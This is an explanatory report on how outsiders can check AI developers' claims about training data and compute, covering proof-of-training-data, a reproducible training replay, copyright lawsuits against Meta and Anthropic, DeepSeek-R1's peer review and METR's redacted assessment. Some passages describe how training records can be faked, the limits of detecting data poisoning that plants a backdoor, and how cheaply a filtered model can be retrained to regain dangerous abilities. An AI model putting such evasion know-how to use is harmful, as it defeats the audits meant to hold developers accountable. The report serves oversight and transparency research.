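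### Checking records of the training run

A developer could let a trusted outsider, called a verifier, inspect records of its training run. One method is proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a way to prove ownership of a model. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), the developer provides a series of checkpoints, a list of the data used between them, and the state of the optimizer (the software that adjusts the weights). The verifier picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the developer's.

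Later researchers found ways to fake such records. A dishonest developer could choose starting weights close to the finished model, or create data that pushes the weights in a convenient direction. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a stricter method, proof-of-training-data. The developer must calculate both the starting weights and the order of the data from a digital fingerprint of the dataset. Changing one character of the dataset changes the entire order, so the developer cannot easily build a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

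The verifier also needs a cheap way to check that the developer used the listed data. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen:

memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

This value jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on a document and then fades. The verifier calculates it for a sample of documents around the relevant checkpoints. If the jump is missing, the developer may have skipped the data or invented the checkpoint. Sampling 1 percent of the data takes about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, plus the compute needed to repeat any suspicious stretches of training. In experiments with a small GPT-2 model, the test could detect that a developer had skipped as little as 5 percent of the data in a stretch.

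Undisclosed additions are harder to catch, because the verifier cannot measure memorization of a document it does not have. A large addition moves the weights unusually far between checkpoints, and repeating that stretch of training without the extra data produces visibly different weights. Choi and colleagues detected an addition of 5 percent this way, or about 25 million tokens in a stretch of about 490 million. The 250 documents that created a backdoor in the poisoning experiments totaled 420,000 tokens, less than a fiftieth as much.

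A verifier could miss the addition of a few documents even when repeating the right stretch of training. Rerunning the same training on different chips produces slightly different weights, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and the effect of a few documents can fall within that tolerance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect backdoors or copyright violations. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot fix the data in advance.

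### Replaying Open-1B

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues built Open-1B to eliminate that tolerance. Reruns differ because of rounding. On a calculator that keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Chips keep more digits, but they add numbers in different orders, which produces tiny differences that each training step carries forward.

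Most training software has a "deterministic" mode that gives the same result every time on one machine, but not across different kinds of chips. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, and Nvidia's normally keep them. RepOps, software by Donaghy and colleagues, fixes the order of addition and sets one rule for each of these cases. Where hardware differs, it follows the least capable chip, so every machine treats extremely small numbers as zero.

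Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on 48 Nvidia H100 chips in six machines. In each of 80,957 steps, every chip calculated adjustments to the weights from its share of the data, and the software combined the adjustments in a fixed order. To check a step, an auditor uses a single machine to do each chip's work in turn and add the results in the same order. The auditor then compares a fingerprint of the result with the one the team published for that step. Any difference, even in one bit, means the step did not happen as described.

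A typical training step took 28 seconds on the cluster, so replaying it would take roughly 22 minutes on one H100 and longer on an ordinary computer. The guarantee covers only the steps that someone has replayed, and replaying all of them takes about as much computing as the original run, or 32,000 GPU-hours.

Training this way is much slower than with PyTorch, the standard software:

| Method, on 48 chips | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
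|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit numbers | 1,136,000 | – |
| RepOps, 16-bit numbers | 129,100 | 8.8 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit numbers | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit numbers, with a fingerprint every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducibility makes training about five times slower, but that figure excludes the fingerprints auditors need. Using 8-bit numbers to recover some speed may also have made the model worse. Its loss drifted about 0.2 from that of an otherwise similar 16-bit model, presumably upward.

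### Could it work for frontier models?

Training a larger model this way is mathematically possible but would be expensive. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, or about $62 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed. A fivefold slowdown would raise that to more than $300 million. Few companies would voluntarily accept the extra cost or the delay.

The slowdown could also change with scale. It fell from 6.8 times on one machine to 5.2 times on six, partly because a slow network slowed PyTorch too. But combining results across machines in a fixed order took 1.1 times as long as the standard method on two machines and 3.5 times as long on six. Meta's cluster had the equivalent of about 2,000 such machines, so six are too few to predict the slowdown at that scale.

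A large, closed model would be harder to audit than Open-1B. Training Open-1B takes about 10 bytes of memory per parameter, including the optimizer state. At that rate, a model with 405 billion parameters would need about 4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Professional auditors could instead use the same type of chip as the developer. The software then wouldn't have to produce matching results on every other type, and training would probably be faster. A closed developer would also want to keep its data and weights secret. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

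Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in the method. Gensyn launched a token sale in December 2025 for a network that sells AI computing, and it advertises "deterministic verification" as a feature. It uses RepOps in Verde, its system for checking work done on untrusted machines. Donaghy and colleagues released their training code and audit tool but call RepOps "proprietary". An auditor who uses the audit tool checks Gensyn's model with Gensyn's software, so an independently written version would provide stronger evidence.

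### What each method could settle

The table applies these methods to statements that developers commonly make. The last column assumes that auditors replay every step of pretraining.

| Statement in a report | With the model alone | With training records | With a full replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pretraining tokens | Untouched | Could expose a large overstatement | Could confirm it |
| All text was public or licensed | Extraction can identify a text, but not the terms of its use | Could identify most texts, but not licenses | Could identify every text, but not licenses |
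| No synthetic data in pretraining | Untouched | Could refute it if the verifier recognizes such text | Could refute it in the same way, with no hidden data |
| A named dataset was left out | Extraction could refute it, and ranking tests could support it | Could expose a large addition, but not a few documents | Could confirm it |
| Number and type of chips | Untouched | Largely untouched | Untouched |
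| Tasks used in reinforcement learning | Largely untouched | Outside the method | Outside Open-1B's audit |

Even a full replay cannot confirm which chips a developer used, because the method is designed to give the same result on any chip. It also cannot show that a publisher agreed to license its books. Someone has to see the contracts to check that, and a court can order a developer to produce them.

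## What courts, peer reviewers and evaluators with inside access found

In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. Authors who sued Meta and Anthropic used it to learn where the companies had obtained millions of books. Journal reviewers and invited evaluators have less power, because a developer can withdraw its paper or refuse a request, but they have still uncovered facts that developers had omitted from their own documents.

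### The books behind Llama

Meta's February 2023 report on the first Llama models listed two collections of books that together made up 4.5 percent of the data mixture: Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright, and Books3, which Meta described as a publicly available dataset. Books3 held almost 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. In July 2023, Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta, and their complaint relied on the report's listing of Books3.

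Less than two weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 with a report that described the data only as a new mix from "publicly available sources". The lawsuit may not have caused the change, since Meta had presumably written most of the report by then. The model card for Llama 3.1 used the same phrase.

Discovery showed that the phrase could cover pirated work. Meta had downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), an online collection of pirated books and articles, and later Anna's Archive, which combines several such collections. According to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), the authors dated the first LibGen download to October 2022, before the first Llama report, and said Meta had used it only to test whether the books made good training data. An accurate list of the data in a final training run can therefore omit data that the developer used in experiments.

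Legal Newsline reports that Meta's head of generative AI had also discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, but individual authors rather than publishers often held the rights. Meta gave up on licensing after it downloaded LibGen. According to the Authors Guild, the court found that Meta had acquired at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books. In an internal email unsealed during the case, a Meta manager listed precautions for training on LibGen, including not disclosing its use.

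Anyone can download LibGen, so Meta could call it "publicly available" without stating anything false. Readers would have needed the name of the collection to understand what the phrase meant.

Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) explains that Meta also used the books in post-training, to keep its models from reproducing memorized text. This makes it harder for outsiders to show, by extracting text, that a book was in the training data, but not impossible, since Llama 3.1 had memorized some books so heavily that researchers chose them for their extraction tests.

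In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, an exception to copyright. According to Publishers Weekly, he stressed that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and that he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful in general. The decision binds only the 13 plaintiffs. It left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that also uploads files. The ruling did not require Meta to describe its data more fully in future reports.

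### Anthropic's pirated and scanned books

Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3 described the training data as public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from labeling services and contractors, and data that Anthropic generated itself. The card did not mention books.

Authors led by the novelist Andrea Bartz sued Anthropic that August. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries, starting in 2021. It had later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Readers could not have learned about the pirated downloads or the scanning from the model card.

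The parties settled before trial. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (July 2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. By April, rightsholders had claimed 91.3 percent of the works. The settlement sets no precedent for other developers, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

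The settlement also produced a list of titles, which neither model cards nor European summaries provide, so a novelist can check whether her book is on it. The list covers only about 7 percent of the pirated copies, partly because a work had to have a standard book number and a timely US copyright registration, and partly because Anthropic had downloaded some books more than once. The list shows that Anthropic downloaded a book, but not which Claude model, if any, was trained on it. The court did not need to settle that because the class consists of people whose books Anthropic downloaded.

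Some filings in the case remained sealed until January 21, 2026, and class members objected that this had left them too little time to judge the settlement. The court disagreed because its main rulings were public and gave enough of the facts.

The European Union can fine a company up to 3 percent of its turnover for an inadequate summary, so a company would need a turnover of $50 billion before its fine could match the $1.5 billion payment.

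Discovery also depends on the evidence surviving. OpenAI never identified the contents of Books1 and Books2, the two datasets that supplied 16 percent of GPT-3's training mixture. Court filings unsealed in 2024 in a case brought by authors revealed that OpenAI had deleted both. The authors' lawyers estimated that the datasets had contained more than 100,000 published books. The token counts in OpenAI's table total 67 billion, enough for about 500,000 books of 100,000 words each. With the files gone, a court would have to reconstruct their contents from emails and testimony.

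### The peer review of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with a report that described the training method but gave no figures for cost or hardware, as heise online's *Deepseek-R1* notes. *Nature* published a revised version of the report that September. R1 was the first major language model to go through formal peer review, according to CGTN (2025).

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 training cost first appeared in the new version's supplementary material. The final run took 80 hours on 512 chips, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*. That is about 41,000 of DeepSeek's total of 147,000 GPU-hours. According to the supplementary material, most of the rest went to R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by reinforcement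 learning alone. DeepSeek's cost for R1 therefore includes a major experiment, while its $5.6 million for V3 covers only the final run, so readers need the breakdown to compare the two.

Reviewers asked DeepSeek to give more detail on the training data and safety, and to describe the model in less human terms. In reply, DeepSeek listed its reinforcement-learning tasks by type, including about 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science and engineering, counts that few developers publish.

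DeepSeek also said it had tried to keep test questions out of the data by removing any text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or reference answer. This eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek conceded that the method misses paraphrased questions, so scores on older tests could still be inflated. Readers of the January report did not have the information to take this into account.

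DeepSeek added safety tests comparing R1 with other leading models. It rated R1's safety on its own as moderate and reported better results when a separate filter screened requests and answers. People who download the weights can run R1 without the filter, so the moderate rating matters more for them.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, welcomed the precedent. Without such openness, he said, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not". But reviewers normally judge what authors send them and do not inspect company logs or a full corpus, so they could ask DeepSeek for a GPU-hour figure but not confirm it. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the review left open questions about how the models work, even with the weights available.

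Peer review also has no hold on a developer's next model, and DeepSeek left GPU-hours and cost out of its V4 report.

### Accusations of distillation

The R1 reviewers also took up OpenAI's January 2025 statement that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples written by those models, but acknowledged that the base model's training data included some web pages containing AI-written text.

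That reply distinguishes deliberate distillation from accidental exposure, which almost any developer that crawls the web will have. Either could lead a model to sound like ChatGPT or even give its name as ChatGPT. Tunstall told *Nature* that he could not be certain DeepSeek's denial was true. But other laboratories had obtained similar gains with reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek would not have needed OpenAI's answers to build R1. This makes the denial more plausible but does not confirm it.

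Anthropic made a more specific accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. A White House adviser later also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

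Even if every exchange went into training, a description of the pretraining mixture would not reveal it. At 1,000 tokens each, 3.4 million exchanges come to 3.4 billion tokens, or 0.02 percent of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. The same exchanges could matter a great deal in post-training, where DeepSeek used about 800,000 example answers to train R1.

The accused companies' reports do not settle the question. Moonshot's Kimi K2 report describes using a model to rewrite articles and mathematical texts, but the method would work with any capable model. DeepSeek describes filtering machine-written pages out of V4's pretraining data, but that filtering has no bearing on the answers it used later.

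Anthropic's evidence is its own account records, which could show who asked Claude for what, but not what they did with the answers. The accused developers have the training data that would show that. A court could order both sides to produce their records. Outsiders, who have neither set of records, should give the accusations more weight than rumor but less than the findings about books, which rest on the defendants' own documents.

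### METR's redacted assessment

Evaluators with inside access can see records that a developer does not intend to publish. Their independence depends largely on what they may publish, and METR has worked under several arrangements. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share findings outside the companies, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. For a report in May 2026, METR gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a say over which non-public evidence it could disclose, but no editorial control. METR (2026) stated in its September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had been able to edit the text before METR approved it.

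METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, had the most revealing arrangement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers could therefore tell whether a finding had little published support because Anthropic had withheld evidence or because the evidence was weak.

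| Work | What METR could examine | What the developer controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | The models | Any disclosure of findings |
| Report on four developers, May 2026 | Internal models and their written reasoning; non-public evidence | Which non-public evidence METR could publish |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days of testing | Edits to the summary, subject to METR's approval |
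| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Training metrics, scores for unreleased models, staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information |

METR used its right to report that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

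Redactions can change what readers learn from a report, as the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

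The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how uncertain that estimate was and how close it was to a threshold. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy depends on thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

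In the larger assessment, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can check only part of this. The main published analysis, which uses benchmark scores, gives a figure of 1.9. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The public evidence alone is therefore not enough to tell whether research barely accelerated or almost tripled its pace.

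METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Outsiders cannot repeat that step, because Anthropic does not publish the compute used for each model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its research. He infers that the redacted case is stronger than the published one. That is plausible, though METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations.

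Under these arrangements, METR (2026) judged in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and coarsely worded staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, for that work, METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission can evidently still publish an unwelcome verdict, but it is unknown how far this dependence softens other verdicts.

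### Confidential review or publication

In the two book cases and the two reviews, outsiders learned something that the developer's public documents had left out. These four cases cannot show how often developers across the industry hide something important. Authors sued because they already suspected that the companies had copied their books, so the court records deal with books and contain little about poisoned documents, private information or hazardous biology. DeepSeek and Anthropic volunteered for review, which a developer with more to hide would be less likely to do.

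The cases are more useful for comparing the routes by which facts came out:

| Case | What gave outsiders access | Time until publication | What the public can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's books | Court order | 32 months after the first LibGen download | Rulings and unsealed documents |
| Anthropic's books | Court order | About four years after the first pirated downloads | Rulings and a list of works |
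| DeepSeek-R1 | A condition of publication in a journal | Eight months after the first report | The revised paper and the reviewers' correspondence |
| Anthropic's research speed | The company's permission | About three months after the Risk Report | METR's conclusions and part of the evidence |

The courts were the slowest but gave the public the most evidence. By the time Chhabria ruled, Meta had replaced Llama 3.1 with Llama 4. METR was much faster and studied models that Anthropic had not released, but it could publish less of what it saw. If AI research is accelerating, speed matters more, because facts about a model two generations old are of little use to anyone deciding whether to restrain the next one.

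In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues for confidential review of compute and training information, which it describes as commercially sensitive, and offers evaluators deep access instead of publishing it. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, though Anthropic can require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

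Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on evaluators' judgment, although she works at an evaluator, METR. She says companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should mainly produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, which they can rarely discuss in private for legal and competitive reasons. Outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards, and readers could tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that trade secrets will prevent full publication.

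Her last point is the hardest to answer in a confidential system. If METR had missed an error in Anthropic's training metrics, no reader of the published assessment could find it. A second evaluator with the same access could, but Anthropic would have to grant that access too.

Some of the redacted evidence could be shared with public authorities without reaching competitors. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 27 a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full assessment or an explanation of the redactions. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

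The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public, but did not prevent the company from sharing it with Parliament in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. This is a good answer to the reason Anthropic gave, because a committee does not train models and could accelerate other developers only through a leak, a risk Anthropic had already accepted with METR. Members of Parliament might struggle to interpret training metrics, but they could question METR and Anthropic about them, and unlike METR, they are accountable to voters.

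## Why developers withhold training details, and the replies

Anthropic redacted METR's assessment because the details might help other developers. Developers also withhold training details to avoid copyright lawsuits, keep others from copying dangerous methods, protect privacy, comply with license terms, and save the cost of documentation. Each reason justifies withholding some details more than others. For example, a company may have good grounds for withholding its reinforcement learning tasks but not the number of tokens it trained on.

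### Copyright liability

A developer that names its sources makes it easier for copyright holders to sue. The writers who sued Meta relied on the Llama report's mention of Books3. Even a developer that expects to win has reason to avoid a lawsuit, since Meta won its fair-use ruling only after two years of litigation.

The penalties for disclosing too little are small compared with what a copyright case can cost. Shen and colleagues put the maximum under California's unfair competition law, the likely means of enforcing AB 2013, at $2,500 per violation. At that rate, it would take 600,000 violations to match the $1.5 billion that Anthropic is paying to settle a copyright lawsuit over books. Private lawsuits add little pressure. A novelist suing over an incomplete disclosure would have to show that the missing information, rather than the training, cost her money, and she could not collect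 the penalty.

But secrecy protects developers less than they might hope. Authors sued Anthropic even though its model card did not mention books, and the judge objected only to the pirated books. Fear of liability explains why developers withhold details, but it is a poor justification, because the developers with the most to hide are those that obtained their data unlawfully.

### Trade secrets

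xAI makes the trade-secret argument at length in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked a federal court to block AB 2013. The company argues that models differ largely because of the unusual data behind them. In its example of legal text, many developers would think of taking rulings from the courts' own websites, fewer would think of Justia, another source of legal documents, and one developer might assemble its own collection of legal briefs. A competitor that saw these sources on a list could get the same material. xAI makes similar claims about how much data it uses, how it combines public and private sources, and how it cleans them. It adds that consumers care about how well a model performs, so only competitors would benefit from the disclosures.

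Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies have relatively few legal protections for their technology besides trade secret law. Karthik Kumar, a lawyer with no role in xAI's case, partly supports its position in Finnegan's *What xAI's Challenge to California's Generative AI Disclosure Law Means* (2026). He thinks details of how a company cleans and processes its data could reveal its strategy.

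Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claim too general. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or distinctively cleaned. Bernal also thought it "strained credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the disclosures. xAI could still win later with more specific evidence.

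Loring observes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their California summaries without apparent difficulty. This shows that a vague summary need not reveal a secret, though a detailed one might. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) gives the example of a company that has invented a better rule for choosing documents. The company can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the rule.

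Hattingh also sees a reason for lawmakers to act early. When a company claims that a regulation has taken its property, American courts consider whether the company could reasonably have expected protection when it invested. Descriptions of AI training data are too new to have a long tradition of protection. If lawmakers leave them unregulated for many years, developers will have a stronger claim.

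### What a rival would gain

The value of a disclosure to a competitor depends on what else the competitor would need in order to use it.

| Disclosure | What a rival could do with it | What the rival would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| List of sources | Collect public sources it had missed, or approach the same licensors | Data under exclusive contracts; the method of selecting pages |
| Data mixture | Skip some of the experiments used to find a good balance | Evidence that the balance suits its own data and model |
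| Filter | Run the same filter on its own pages, if it gets the code or classifier | Nearly everything, if it gets only a phrase such as "quality filtering" |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | Adopt the training method | The tasks, graders and chips, and feedback from users |

A source list helps a rival little if the sources are well known or under exclusive contract. It helps most when it reveals an obscure source that anyone can use, as in xAI's example. Such sources exist, but they hardly justify withholding the rest of the list.

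A full recipe is worth more to a rival. IBM spent a fifth of its Granite 3 budget finding good training settings, so a rival that could reuse those settings might save up to that much. Published work clearly helps competitors. Motif 3, for example, makes heavy use of Nvidia's Nemotron datasets.

Secrecy probably protects the most in reinforcement learning, because developers spend heavily on building tasks and graders. But some of their advantage does not depend on secrecy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A rival that knew exactly how they did this would still lack those users.

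A rival can also hire the people who wrote a training recipe. xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken with them. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

Companies do publish valuable work when they expect to profit from it. Three days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot had too little computing capacity to accept new subscribers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines, which could help Moonshot compete with American developers. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) notes that Nvidia, which sells chips to people who train models, releases a good amount of the data behind its Nemotron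 models, but not all of it.

### What the open-weight lag can show

If secrecy protects a lead, the size of the lead should be some evidence of how well it works. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a performance index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

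The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so nearly a third of the three-month lag has accumulated since then.

Other measures give different results. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites a third index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison made after DeepSeek released R1, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. Public tests may therefore understate the lag, because developers of open models have been able to study them.

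Estimates of the past gap between open and closed models also disagree. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around the release of R1 in January 2025, whereas *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the largest, almost ten months, with DeepSeek-V3, which was released a month earlier. Both could be right, because R1 was a better model than V3. But a measure that can change this much in a month is a poor way to judge the effects of disclosure.

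The figures do show that closed developers' secrecy has not kept competitors more than several months behind on public tests. They do not show how large the lag would be if closed developers published everything. Secrecy might be useless, or it might be the only reason there is a lag at all. Several other things affect the lag as well:

- Moonshot keeps its training data secret too, so Kimi's position is not a test of what happens when developers disclose more.
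- Competitors can distill a closed model by collecting its answers, and a shorter technical report does nothing to stop them.
- A follower with fewer chips could trail by months even if it knew every detail of the leader's method.
- Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out.

A three-month lead can still be very valuable to a company whose customers switch to the best model. The lag is therefore a reason to doubt that secrecy protects a company for long, but it doesn't prove that secrecy has no commercial value.

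### Misuse

When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training details, it cited safety as well as competition. The safety concern is reasonable for methods that produce a dangerous ability. Moonshot explained how Kimi K3.1 Pro learned to hack, and while cautious developers can use that explanation to avoid training the ability into their own models, anyone else can use it to reproduce the ability.

Safety filters raise the same difficulty. *Deep Ignorance* showed that retraining a filtered model takes little compute, so an attacker's main obstacle is finding suitable training text. A list of the documents a filter removed would largely solve that problem. A capable attacker could compile a similar list, but developers have no reason to provide one.

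This justifies withholding the documents and perhaps the filter's list of terms, but not the filter's error rate, the share of data it removed, the number of training tokens or the names of newspapers that licensed their archives, none of which would help someone build a weapon. Secrecy can also create risks. Hattingh notes that outsiders use information about a model's data sources to judge whether someone could have poisoned the data.

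### Privacy, license terms and cost

Publishing a corpus can expose the people in it. Anyone who downloads CommonPool also gets the passports and résumés it contains. Even radical proposals for openness exempt personal data. According to Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would let everyone see nearly all AI research but keep customer data secret.

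A tool that only shows whether a document is in the training data can cause harm too. A stranger could use it to find out whether someone had posted in a support group for addicts. A developer could let people ask only about themselves, though it would then have to verify who they are. Privacy is no reason to withhold totals, such as how many identity documents a developer's checks found.

Contracts can also limit disclosure. A publisher may license its archive on condition that the developer does not redistribute it or reveal the price. The developer could still disclose that it licensed news articles and that a contract prevents it from naming the publisher. A less respectable reason for withholding details is that the developer may have broken someone's terms. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to build competing models, though Shen and colleagues note doubts that such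 terms are enforceable. A developer that disclosed it had used an OpenAI model to generate its synthetic data might be admitting a breach.

xAI objects to the cost of finding and summarizing information about the datasets behind every model it has released. This objection is less convincing because xAI says in its own motion that it protects its secrets by giving employees access only to the datasets they need, and only for as long as they need them. To do this, xAI must already know which datasets it has.

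Reporting is a heavier burden for old models, whose engineers may have left, and for small companies. Shen and colleagues warn against rules that overburden small companies without changing what large ones do. But many of the basic facts take little work to report, because a developer already has to count tokens and reserve chips to train a model. Checking every test for overlap with the training data takes more work.

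### Three ways disclosure can fail

Shen and colleagues argued in January 2026 that even if a developer overcomes all these objections and discloses what the law requires, the disclosure may achieve little. Their paper, subtitled "Three Disclosure Fallacies", describes three gaps between what people expect disclosure to do and what it does.

One is the specification gap, between a rule's goal and the information it requires. Shen and colleagues list the least disclosure that would serve each of several goals, and how anyone could check it:

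| Goal | Least disclosure needed | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a model trained on your name and likeness | A query tool for the training data | You can test whether the model reveals them, but not confirm that they were absent |
| Avoid products that use personal data | A statement about personal information | Users have no way to test it thoroughly |
| Find test questions in the training data | A query tool | An outsider needs the data, though the model's answers may offer clues |
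| Choose products made by fairly paid data workers | Details of who did the work and for what pay | Consumers currently cannot |

Information about training data is not enough for some goals. For example, a regulator worried about bias might ask for proof that the data represents the whole population. But representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give extra weight to an underrepresented group during training.

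Shen and colleagues use American food labels to illustrate the next gap, between a rule and its enforcement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture review labels under different definitions, and the Federal Trade Commission polices advertising. Stores carry hundreds of thousands of health and nutrition claims, but from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Federal law lets competitors sue over labels but not consumers. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over the label on a pomegranate drink, while the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing POM over POM's own health claims.

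Disclosures about AI training data are harder to check than food labels, because a laboratory can measure what is in a carton of juice, but nobody can recover a full list of the training data from a finished model. California also made its disclosure rule, AB 2013, harder to enforce. Early versions required "a description" of the data, but after objections from industry, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and replaced exact counts of data points with ranges.

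Finally, an accurate disclosure may not lead anyone to behave better. When American law required food makers to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed sesame, because companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. People with allergies then had fewer foods to choose from. Google's California disclosure is similarly cautious. Google states that its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. This protects Google from the charge of hiding something, but a photographer cannot tell from it whether Google used her pictures.

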